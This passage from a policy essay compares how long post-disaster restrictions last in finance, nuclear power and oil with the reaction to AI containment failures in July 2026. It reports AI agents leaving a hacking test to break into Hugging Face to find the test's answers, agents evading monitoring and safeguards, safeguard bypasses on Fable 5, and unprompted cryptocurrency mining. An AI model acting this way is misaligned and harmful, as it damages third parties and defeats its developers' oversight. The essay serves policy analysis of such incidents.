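Alarm may still help restrictions last by producing large majorities. In *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, Patashnik and Zelizer cite Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan's finding that the more members of Congress vote against a law, the more likely a later Congress is to amend it. The Oil Pollution Act passed unanimously and Germany's closing dates for nuclear plants by 513 votes to 79, and both lasted. But in 1988 Congress voted overwhelmingly to add prescription drug coverage to Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, and repealed it about a year later, after opponents had falsely told all pensioners that they would pay the highest premium.

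Close votes are a better test of whether adoption itself matters, because a measure that wins 51 per cent has almost the same support as one that wins 49. In American state referendums since 1900, measures that barely passed were about 40 percentage points more likely to be in force decades later than measures that barely failed. This is good evidence that adopting a restriction has a lasting effect of its own, but it doesn't show whether adopting one four months after a disaster is better than waiting until forty months after.

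### Coffee's regulatory sine curve

Much of the argument about what happens after a law passes comes from finance, where laws tend to follow crashes. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that reforms weaken in a predictable way. Investors are numerous and scattered, while banks are few, rich and well organised, so banks usually win. A crisis gives ambitious politicians a reason to organise the public, and they pass a law. When the crisis subsides, the banks regain their advantage. Agencies then implement the law hesitantly and enforce it weakly, and eventually Congress cuts it back. Coffee calls this pattern the "Regulatory Sine Curve". It implies that reformers should act fast, because they will not get as good a chance again until the next crash.

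Coffee's best evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) describes how regulators and Congress weakened it within eight years. Regulators drafted limits on bankers' incentive pay but never adopted them. They also relaxed the Volcker rule, which restricts banks from trading on their own account. Congress raised the asset threshold for the strictest bank supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion.

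Coffee's own account also includes long delays before rules were loosened. The American securities laws of the 1930s and the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banking from dealing in securities, stood largely untouched for about half a century. The European Union had hardly loosened its reforms by 2018, and Coffee suggests this is because no single party can take control there, as one can in Washington. The curve therefore has no fixed length, a weakness it shares with Downs's cycle.

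Coffee's oldest example, the Bubble Act of 1720, fails because Parliament passed it that June, before the South Sea Company's shares collapsed. He describes the act, which restricted the founding of companies, as an infuriated Parliament's reaction to the collapse. He also notes that the company supported the act because it wanted to suppress its competitors.

### Romano's case for sunset clauses

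Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, looks at many of the same laws and worries that they last too long. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, she argues that Congress acts fastest when it knows least about what went wrong. Legislators cannot risk looking idle, so they pick up proposals already written for other purposes. Kingdon thought such proposals helped a policy window to produce a law, but Romano considers them a large part of the problem. The American system then makes the resulting mistakes very hard to repeal. Romano calls this pattern an "Iron Law" in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*.

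A good example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed a series of accounting scandals. Congress took a requirement for auditors to check internal controls from a 1991 banking law and applied it to public companies of every size. The requirement was very expensive for small companies, but Congress didn't exempt even the smallest until eight years later. Coffee accepts that this provision went too far.

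Romano (2024) also finds that financial crises are statistically associated with legislation, and that the regulatory effect of crisis laws differs significantly from that of other laws, though not necessarily for the worse.

Romano proposes that crisis laws expire after five or six years unless Congress passes them again. Each law would state in advance how to judge its success. Independent experts, appointed by Congress and the president, would recommend keeping, changing or ending it, and Congress would vote on their recommendation even if the responsible committees did nothing. She would also let regulators grant waivers and test different rules on a small scale.

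According to Romano, Coffee objects that the industry would control the review and that agencies already correct the worst mistakes. She replies that congressional hearings are more visible than rule-writing inside an agency, and that unions, pension funds and trial lawyers lobby in quiet years too. She also argues that he contradicts himself, since agencies under the industry's influence could not be relied on to improve bad laws. But his two points are compatible, because an agency that listens mainly to banks would quickly fix rules that cost banks too much and leave alone rules that were too lenient.

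The evidence that sunset reviews work is limited and mostly qualitative, as Romano acknowledges. Thirty-five American states adopted them for their agencies in the late 1970s. The reviews led states to close some minor agencies and improve others, but many states stopped doing them because of the time and cost.

The accident cases suggest that the effect of a sunset clause depends on who suffers if the law lapses. When Switzerland's ten-year moratorium on new reactors expired, voters declined to renew it. When the Price-Anderson Act was due to expire, the nuclear industry needed Congress to renew its protection against unlimited claims, and Congress made it accept about ten times as much liability in return. An expiry date on a restriction helps the industry, which only has to wait, so reformers gain more from putting one on something the industry needs.

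Romano's argument about ignorance is also weaker for many accidents than for a banking crisis. The NRC's task force identified the missing instruments at Three Mile Island within four months. More time also doesn't guarantee good rules. By Romano's own account, banking experts spent six years on the second version of the Basel accords, the international rules on how much capital banks must hold, without much press attention. Yet she believes the accords encouraged banks to buy large amounts of the mortgage securities that later collapsed. She concludes that rules should be reviewed regularly, but the example is equally good evidence against her view that waiting produces better rules.

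### Patashnik's groups with a stake

Patashnik studied what happened to American reforms after they passed and found, in *Reforms at Risk*, that the ones that last break up the old arrangement of interests and create a new one. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also arranged to abolish the board that had protected them from competition. Airlines then rebuilt their businesses or went under, and soon few could have gone back. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed loopholes and spread the benefit thinly across all taxpayers. But Congress did not change its procedures for tax bills, lobbyists kept their access, and the loopholes returned. Washington Monthly's *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020) similarly summarises the wider research as showing that attention gets laws passed, and that the groups that come to depend on those laws make them hard to repeal.

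This explains several cases in the table better than timing does. Italy's closures removed the people who would have defended its reactors, and German operators stopped ordering fuel and training staff. Once tanker owners had paid for double hulls, a return to single hulls would mainly have helped their competitors.

Safety rules are particularly hard to keep in place because the people they save do not know who they are, whereas a pensioner notices a missing cheque. Somebody else therefore needs a reason to defend the rules. For example, the emergency-planning rule gave counties a say over reactors, and the Oil Pollution Act set up citizens' councils in Alaska and made the industry pay for them.

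Patashnik and Zelizer are cautious about how far the theory goes because researchers have tended to study programmes that did build up support. Those cases show that it can happen, but not how often. The reasoning can also become circular, since anyone looking at a rule that lasted can probably find some group that liked it.

Restrictions may outlast the alarm in large part because of inertia. Patashnik and Zelizer cite an estimate that a federal spending programme has a 1 per cent chance of ending in each of its first ten years. At that rate, about 90 per cent would last ten years. Restrictions are probably less likely to last that long, because they have opponents from the start.

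### Survival on paper and in practice

Congress repealed Glass-Steagall's separation of banking from securities dealing in 1999, but the Federal Reserve had already loosened many of the act's prohibitions during the 1980s. A table like the one above would list the act as lasting more than sixty years, although it was in full force for about fifty. Some of the "yes" entries for accidents similarly overstate how much of a restriction survived.

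The NRC's expert committee on reactor safeguards is a current example. Newsroom America notes that the Atomic Energy Act established the committee, so the NRC cannot abolish it. But the agency could narrow the committee's reviews in November 2026 through a direct final rule, which skips the usual proposal stage unless someone objects strongly.

Several checks help to show whether a restriction still works:

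- **Money and staff.** The NRC hired 146 inspectors after Three Mile Island, and its budget rose significantly between 1979 and 1981, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*. Patashnik and Zelizer describe how Republicans in Congress held down the budgets of financial regulators after Dodd-Frank, which few voters would notice. The act's new consumer bureau got its money from the Federal Reserve to avoid this, but in 2025 Congress cut the most it could draw by almost half.
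- **Unwritten rules.** A statute that orders an agency to write rules has little effect until the rules exist. In September 2013, 61 per cent of the Dodd-Frank rules then due were not final. By the following summer the share was 45 per cent, according to The Regulatory Review's *Dodd-Frank’s Regulatory Morass*, which blames the way Congress wrote the law rather than lobbying by banks. The fall also suggests that agencies were still working through the list when Coffee's theory would have them giving up.
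- **Waivers and refusals.** BSEE reportedly waived the well-control rule many times before formally loosening it. Japan's regulator, by contrast, refused a reactor at Tsuruga in 2024, twelve years after parliament created it.
- **Cost to the companies.** A rule that nobody enforces is cheap to obey. The Nation cites a 1995 study which estimated that the stricter regime after Three Mile Island had wiped out over 90 per cent of the profits expected from running existing reactors.

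Fines are harder to interpret. The Nation reports that the NRC's fines and citations dropped markedly by the late 1990s, after pressure from Congress, and treats this as the collapse of enforcement. Fewer fines could also mean that plants were breaking fewer rules, and American reactors were running more reliably by then. The magazine also cites a finding by the Union of Concerned Scientists that the NRC audited only about 5 per cent of activities at plants each year, and a count of fourteen "near-misses" in 2010. It gives no earlier figure for either, so neither is evidence of a decline in enforcement. A rise in near-misses as fines fell would be much stronger evidence.

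## The AI containment failures of July 2026 and the reaction to them

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems. An agent is a program in which an AI model carries out a long task with little supervision. Hugging Face did not know whose model was behind the attack, but five days later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that the models were its own. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were taking an internal test of hacking ability, for which the company had switched off some safeguards, when they left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the test's answers.

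Other developers soon reported similar incidents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three cases in which Claude had breached other organisations' systems, according to *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents* in Becker's Hospital Review. It later disclosed a fourth. Meta reported an incident in early August. On 4 August the British government's AI Security Institute said that agents using an OpenAI model had twice interacted with real outside accounts and services during its own tests, although the task did not require it.

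It is too early to tell whether any restriction adopted since July will last. The case can show only which restrictions people adopted in the first four and a half months and how binding they are.

### What the polls recorded

No published count of news articles or web searches seems to cover these months, so nobody can yet calculate a half-life for the alarm. There are more polls, but most measure attitudes rather than attention. Four polls asked Americans whether AI was moving too fast. Three came before July: Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and a poll cited by YouGov (2026). The fourth, by AP-NORC, appears in Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

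| Survey in 2026 | Share who thought AI was moving too fast |
|---|---|
| Fox News, January (registered voters) | About 60% |
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | 63% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% |
| AP-NORC, published 8 October | 64% |

The question wording varied, so differences of a few points mean little. But if the July incidents had frightened many people who were previously relaxed about AI, the October figure should be clearly higher than the May figure, and it is lower. Most people already thought AI was moving too fast, including 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans at the start of June.

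Worry may have intensified without spreading to many more people. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September, found that 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans considered the risks very serious. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) featured jobs prominently in its headline. A second Quinnipiac poll with the same title, published on 30 September, led with human survival, reporting that 73 per cent were concerned that AI might threaten it and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. However, a computing professor at the university said the results showed much more worry about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

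The September worry is hard to attribute to the July failures. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, and public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. People also had other reasons to dislike AI. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) reported that 27 per cent of workers feared technology would make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. In May, before the failures, seven in ten Americans already opposed an AI data centre in their area, according to Jones's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026).

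AI was still in the news in early December, but often for reasons other than the July failures. Members of both houses questioned Nvidia's chief executive that week about chips diverted to China, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The same newsletter had commissioned a poll that found voters wanted the next president to support a slowdown in AI.

### Earlier incidents that faded

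In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. A small number of the attacks succeeded. These were real attacks on chosen victims, and in that sense worse than the breach at Hugging Face. The report led to a House hearing that December, but apparently to no new restriction on AI developers.

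Another incident looked more like the July one. Around the end of 2025, researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba mentioned in a long technical paper that an agent had started mining cryptocurrency during training without being instructed to. The incident attracted little notice outside the field until March 2026.

### Why people noticed this one

Some of the first commentators pointed to the story's resemblance to science fiction. The programmer Simon Willison titled his piece *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026), and a journalist at Fortune (2026) likened Hugging Face's 23-page report to a "sci-fi novel". Vividness cannot be the whole explanation, though, because an agent that secretly mines cryptocurrency would also make a good story.

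I think who was to blame mattered more. In November 2025 the culprits were foreign spies, and the obvious remedy was to catch them. In July nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, so the blame fell on OpenAI, which was running the test. Hugging Face was also well known and had announced the breach before OpenAI did, which left OpenAI less control over how the public first heard of it.

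The incidents also came close together, like the air crashes that Kingdon's interviewees remembered: several developers and testers reported incidents within about three weeks. On 6 August, the California Democrat Ted Lieu used the continuing hacks to argue for his bill in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

Politicians were already working on AI before July. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported in June that state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI. President Trump had signed an order on AI innovation and security on 2 June (Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026)), and two members of the House had published a draft AI bill the same month. With midterm elections due in November, many politicians also had a reason to speak up. One case cannot show how much each of these causes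 contributed to the reaction.

### Whether the incidents were minor

The July incidents can reasonably be seen as minor and the attention they received as out of proportion. Nobody was hurt. Hugging Face found no sign that the intruder had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI had removed safeguards for the test, so the breach is weak evidence about the products it sells. One of the models was a prototype never meant for release, and by late July OpenAI's review had found nothing else as severe. On this view, the campaign group Public Citizen exaggerated when it called the breach a "historic inflection point" in *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026).

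The argument is right that the damage was small, but it is less useful for judging the danger. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the agent had administrator rights on some of Hugging Face's internal systems and could have rewritten the company's private code. The damage may have been small mainly because the models were only trying to get the answers to a test. OpenAI also seems to have lost track of them. The company wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but state officials said OpenAI identified the models as its own only after Hugging Face had caught the intruder and reported it to the FBI.

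Three Mile Island exposed its neighbours to less radiation than a chest X-ray, but people took it seriously because of what might have happened. People who work on AI policy call such an incident a warning shot, meaning that it reveals a larger danger without being a catastrophe itself. It is doubtful that the public paid too much attention to the July 2026 failures, since polls about the speed of AI barely moved. Most of the visible reaction came from politicians, officials and the industry.

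### Letters and a subpoena

On 3 August the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee announced that they had asked OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). In their letter, dated 31 July, they complained that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the activity while it was happening (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

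Fifteen Republican state attorneys general also wrote to OpenAI on 3 August. In the letter, sent by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they asked the company to stop running tests of this kind until it could show that it could control them. They also told OpenAI to preserve its records and warned that courts could penalize the company for losing them if a lawsuit followed.

A week later, 29 members of Congress, led by the Texas Democrat Greg Casar, asked OpenAI for the logs of the incident (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*, 2026). In a separate letter, Casar's office asked the Speaker to schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). OpenAI replied without releasing the logs, and on 2 September Casar called its answer insufficient. A week after that, the Democratic senator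 Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI about new evidence that its agents had evaded safeguards and monitoring more widely than the company had disclosed (Blumenthal, 2026).

None of the letters could force OpenAI to do anything. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) went further and issued a subpoena, a binding legal demand for information. But it does not restrict what the company can do, and the state can drop its investigation.

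### The bills in Congress

Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Companies that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

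However, the bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. It covers systems that a company offers to others and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year, and it excludes incidents during "structured testing". The July breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model. This somewhat supports Romano's worry that legislators write laws before they understand what went wrong.

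Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan based the FRONTIER Act on their June draft. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. In August, Democrat Suhas Subramanyam tried to add language about containing models and wanted a committee to take up the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

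By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development*, 2026), but they had no consensus and Trump opposed regulation (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Everett and Gold wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026) that the window to act before the midterms was "essentially shut".

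The bills became stricter after that. Democrats won the House in November, and Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let states keep tougher laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how quickly the companies make their models more capable. Hashim and colleagues, who favour strong regulation, consider it the strongest of the three. They note that most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, although the government could order emergency halts almost immediately. Congress has passed none of these bills.

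Delay seems to have led to stronger proposals, as with the British Building Safety Act. This is poor evidence that waiting helps, though, because the September resignations, further disclosures and the election all happened in the meantime.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) explains that developers of the most advanced models are supposed to have four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Developers should also keep their models from accessing other systems in unintended ways, which plainly reflects the summer's incidents.

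The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding, and the vice-president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In mid-October, a White House task force on AI adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December, the task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's aims. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) describes the deadlines as part of a nonbinding agreement. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and the deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

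A voluntary scheme can last, as the American nuclear industry's inspection body, INPO, has. But INPO had its own budget and inspectors from the start. The AI companies have so far promised to hire their own auditors. A president can also dissolve a task force as easily as an interior secretary merged the two offshore regulators.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI disabled the prototype and put stricter controls on its research systems, accepting slower research while it repaired the weaknesses. Its later technical report lists longer-term plans, including regular security testing, more monitoring of its models' written reasoning and a central process for responding to incidents.

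*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, describes several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring that OpenAI had in place on 21 July. When the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) says that the company now monitors all such runs, and all evaluations, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

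On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, so it may not have been a response to the July failures. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

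| Date in 2026 | Step | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| From July | OpenAI's new controls and monitoring | OpenAI can drop them at will |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | In committee |
| 3 August | House request for a briefing | Binds nobody |
| 3 August | Attorneys general ask OpenAI to stop such tests | A request, with a legal warning about keeping records |
| 10 August | House Democrats ask for logs and hearings | Binds nobody |
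| 24 August | Alabama's subpoena | Binding, but only for information |
| 29 September | White House accord | Companies can drop it at will |
| Mid-October | Charter of the White House task force | The president can dissolve the task force |
| 30 November | Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic can end it at will |
| 3 December | Deadline for hiring outside auditors | Nonbinding |
| By 4 December | SAFE, MONITOR and revised FRONTIER proposals | None passed |

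### Compared with the earlier cases

Four and a half months is early to expect a law. Germany took about four months to pass a law setting closing dates for its reactors, but it was largely returning to an earlier policy. The Oil Pollution Act took 17 months and the aircraft certification act took 21.

The looser version of the claim, which requires only that the process start during the alarm, allows a more useful comparison. The NRC opened its rule-making on emergency planning within four months of Three Mile Island, and no federal AI measure has reached that stage. The NRC could also use powers it already had, while all three leading AI proposals would first have to create a regulator within the Commerce Department.

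The congressional calendar is also unfavourable. OpenAI made its disclosure in the nineteenth month of a two-year Congress, three months later in the term than the *Deepwater Horizon* explosion. Any bill that has not passed by early January will lapse. Lieu wants Congress to pass his before then. If he has to reintroduce it, his place in the House Democratic leadership from January should help. But the president could still veto a bill, as Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. At the pace of the Oil Pollution Act, a bill would reach the president in December 2027.

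It is too soon to tell whether attention to the July incidents has faded, because new disclosures and resignations kept AI risk in the news through the autumn. It is also unclear whether OpenAI will keep its extra monitoring once it becomes expensive or slows a release. The first commitment with a deadline is to hire auditors by 31 December, and a company that misses it will face no legal penalty.

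## Timing the response to an AI accident

Well before July 2026, people who work on AI policy were arguing about what governments should do when an AI system causes a serious accident. Some wanted laws, powers and investigators ready in advance. Others thought it reckless to count on an accident to change minds, or feared what a frightened legislature might pass. All of them make assumptions about how governments behave after disasters, and the nuclear, aviation and oil cases can help test those assumptions.

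### Preparing before the accident

The fastest restrictions in those cases came from agencies that already had the power to impose them. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, and the NRC halted reactor licensing without asking Congress. No American agency has a comparable power designed for AI models. Advocates of preparation want legislators to create such a power before an accident happens, and to decide beforehand who will investigate it.

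The treaties that followed Chernobyl are good evidence for this view. Within five months of the explosion, governments adopted two conventions, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping each other after them. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, so the negotiators had texts to work from.

The American government had no such preparation in June 2026, when it wanted to restrict two of Anthropic's models. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass the safeguards on one of them, Fable 5, and get it to find and exploit security flaws. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered even Anthropic's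 own foreign employees, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the department lifted the order on 30 June after a review.

The order took effect almost at once, but it was poorly suited to the problem because export law distinguishes people by nationality, and anyone could have exploited the weakness regardless of nationality. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

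Another gap is the lack of independent investigation. After an air crash, the NTSB can demand evidence from the manufacturer and publish its own account, whereas Hugging Face and OpenAI each investigated the July breach themselves. California has gone some way towards a permanent reporting system. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised the state to collect reports of harm from AI systems and to act on modelling and testing as well as on harm that has already happened. In September 2025, without an accident to prompt it, California passed a law that makes large developers report critical safety incidents. But the law covers a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured, so the July breach may not have qualified.

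The main weakness of preparation is that people prepare for the accident they expect. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, might not have covered the breach that prompted it. The act would also leave the federal cybersecurity agency to decide which companies, models and incidents to cover, so even a standby power would need another round of rule-making before anyone could use it.

A finished bill does not guarantee a vote either. In mid-September, when alarm about AI was high, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their finished bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By early December, Congress still had not passed an AI safety law. Preparation probably does more when it gives an agency usable powers than when it only produces a draft bill.

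### Waiting for a warning shot

Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, argued that a small AI disaster would usually cause confusion, although many people who worry about AI have hoped that one would persuade the public before a large disaster. Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagined an AI system that runs intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients. Hospitals blame power cuts or a bad software update, and lawyers offer whatever explanation protects their clients. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has settled on another explanation or lost interest. Elmore concluded that an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next.

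A comment under Elmore's essay quotes a related argument from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Because a warning shot is by definition an event in which nothing terrible happens, some people will decide that disaster was close and others that the danger was exaggerated. People also get used to small failures, as engineers often do in the years before an industrial accident.

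Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, adds that the warning may never come. If safeguards stop amateurs from misusing AI, the first people to get past them may be determined groups capable of enormous harm. Job losses could build up too gradually to make headlines in any single month. After an attack, officials may not learn that AI was involved until the chance to change AI policy has passed. The first big scandal might also concern something marginal, such as a faked video, and the law that follows might address only that. Leicht compares such a law to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications designed for the previous war.

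The accident record supports much of this, but two of Leicht's claims go too far. The first is that near-misses hardly matter politically. Three Mile Island was close to a pure near-miss, yet it changed how every American reactor operates. The July breach also made national news, although the earlier cryptocurrency-mining agent, which drew little attention for months, fits the claim well. The second claim is that the first shock matters most because everyone has taken a position by the next one. In several cases the second accident did more. Regulators grounded the MAX only after a second crash, and another mine explosion helped the Senate pass its mine safety bill in 2006.

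The response to the July incidents was also hard to predict. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a Semafor report that three senators, including the Republican majority leader, were working on a bipartisan safety bill. Semafor's sources said the main motive was Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. If so, one employee's warning influenced those senators more than a real intrusion did.

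Elmore recommends persuading people before an accident. In one sense campaigners had already done so, since most Americans thought AI was moving too fast before the breach, but the response was still mostly voluntary. This does not refute Elmore, because people can think AI is moving too fast without knowing which measure to demand. But it suggests that a sympathetic public cannot make up for the lack of a regulator.

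Waiting has some merit because an accident reveals causes that nobody had thought important. Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear regulators concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but the cause was a slow leak through a valve. The thick containment building, designed for a large break, still kept most of the radioactive material inside. For AI, that favours introducing general safeguards that can limit harm even if regulators misjudge the cause, such as isolating tests from the internet, before an accident and leaving detailed rules on causes until afterwards.

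### Laws made in alarm

Sceptics of emergency lawmaking can point to the June export order as well as to Romano's financial examples. The order kept two models from every customer for 18 days, presumably including some who used them to find and repair security flaws. Sceptics also argue, more broadly, that an accident involving AI need not lead to a restriction on AI. If an AI-assisted attack takes down a hospital's computers, the better response may be to secure hospitals, since other attackers will use other tools.

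This objection is persuasive when the defence is cheap and works against any attacker, but less so when the developer created the danger, as in July. Hugging Face could have had better security, but it had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

Liability is an alternative to direct restriction. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley proposed making technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A liability law need not specify how to contain a model, so it can do less damage if legislators pass it before they understand what went wrong. It also applies to models built after it passes.

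Liability compensates victims only if they can find out whose model did the harm and the company can pay. The nuclear and oil industries both obtained legal limits on their liability, and AI companies might ask for the same. Liability also deters companies least from the accidents that worry people most, those whose damage could exceed everything the company owns.

### Almost six doublings

METR measures AI progress by "time horizon". This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The 737 MAX law took 21 months from the second crash. If Congress took as long after an AI accident, and the trend continued, the number of doublings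 would be

21 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 5.8

and the horizon would grow by a factor of 2^5.8, or roughly 57.

METR put the time horizon of leading AI models at about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026, although the later figure comes from a new set of harder tasks. If an accident in March 2025 had led Congress to require a licence for any model with a horizon above one hour, the rule would at first have covered only the few most capable models. Twenty months later it would probably have covered many cheap, ordinary ones, whose developers would have had good reason to demand its repeal. A rule that required a particular containment method could instead become too weak, because companies could rely on a barrier that newer models can get through.

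The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. That would put growth over 21 months at about 40 to 90 times. But a systematic error in the human times could make each horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. METR (2026) warned in January that one model's horizon, which it estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, could be anywhere from under 2 hours to more than 20.

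A 57-fold increase in task length also doesn't mean a 57-fold increase in ability. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks that take people two minutes were hardly easier for AI than tasks that take them thirty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller step in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in task length.

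Progress is less even on tasks that a computer cannot check. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's data with figures on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If performance on real work improved at the same rate, it would reach a given horizon only about a year and a half later, but Naam argues that it is improving more slowly.

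None of these figures measures danger. The July breach required hacking skill, but it also required a company to switch off safeguards and fail to contain its test. A duty to report accidents, keep logs or admit inspectors does not go out of date when models improve. Similarly, the disclosure and whistleblower provisions of the MAX law, which Shepardson (2020) reported for Reuters, would also apply to future aircraft designs.

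The comparison also understates the problem because the MAX was grounded for nearly all of those 21 months, which protected passengers during the delay. AI companies have faced no comparable restriction on training and releasing stronger models since July, apart from voluntary pauses.

Agency rulemaking adds to the delay after a law passes. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* explains that the MAX act left much of the work to the FAA. The agency's rule on safety management systems came 61 months after the second crash. At 3.6 months per doubling, a delay that long would imply a more than 100,000-fold increase, so large that it is a good reason not to extend the trend that far.

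### How soon each instrument can bind

| Instrument | Time to take effect in past cases | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Days after the request (Hamaoka) | The company |
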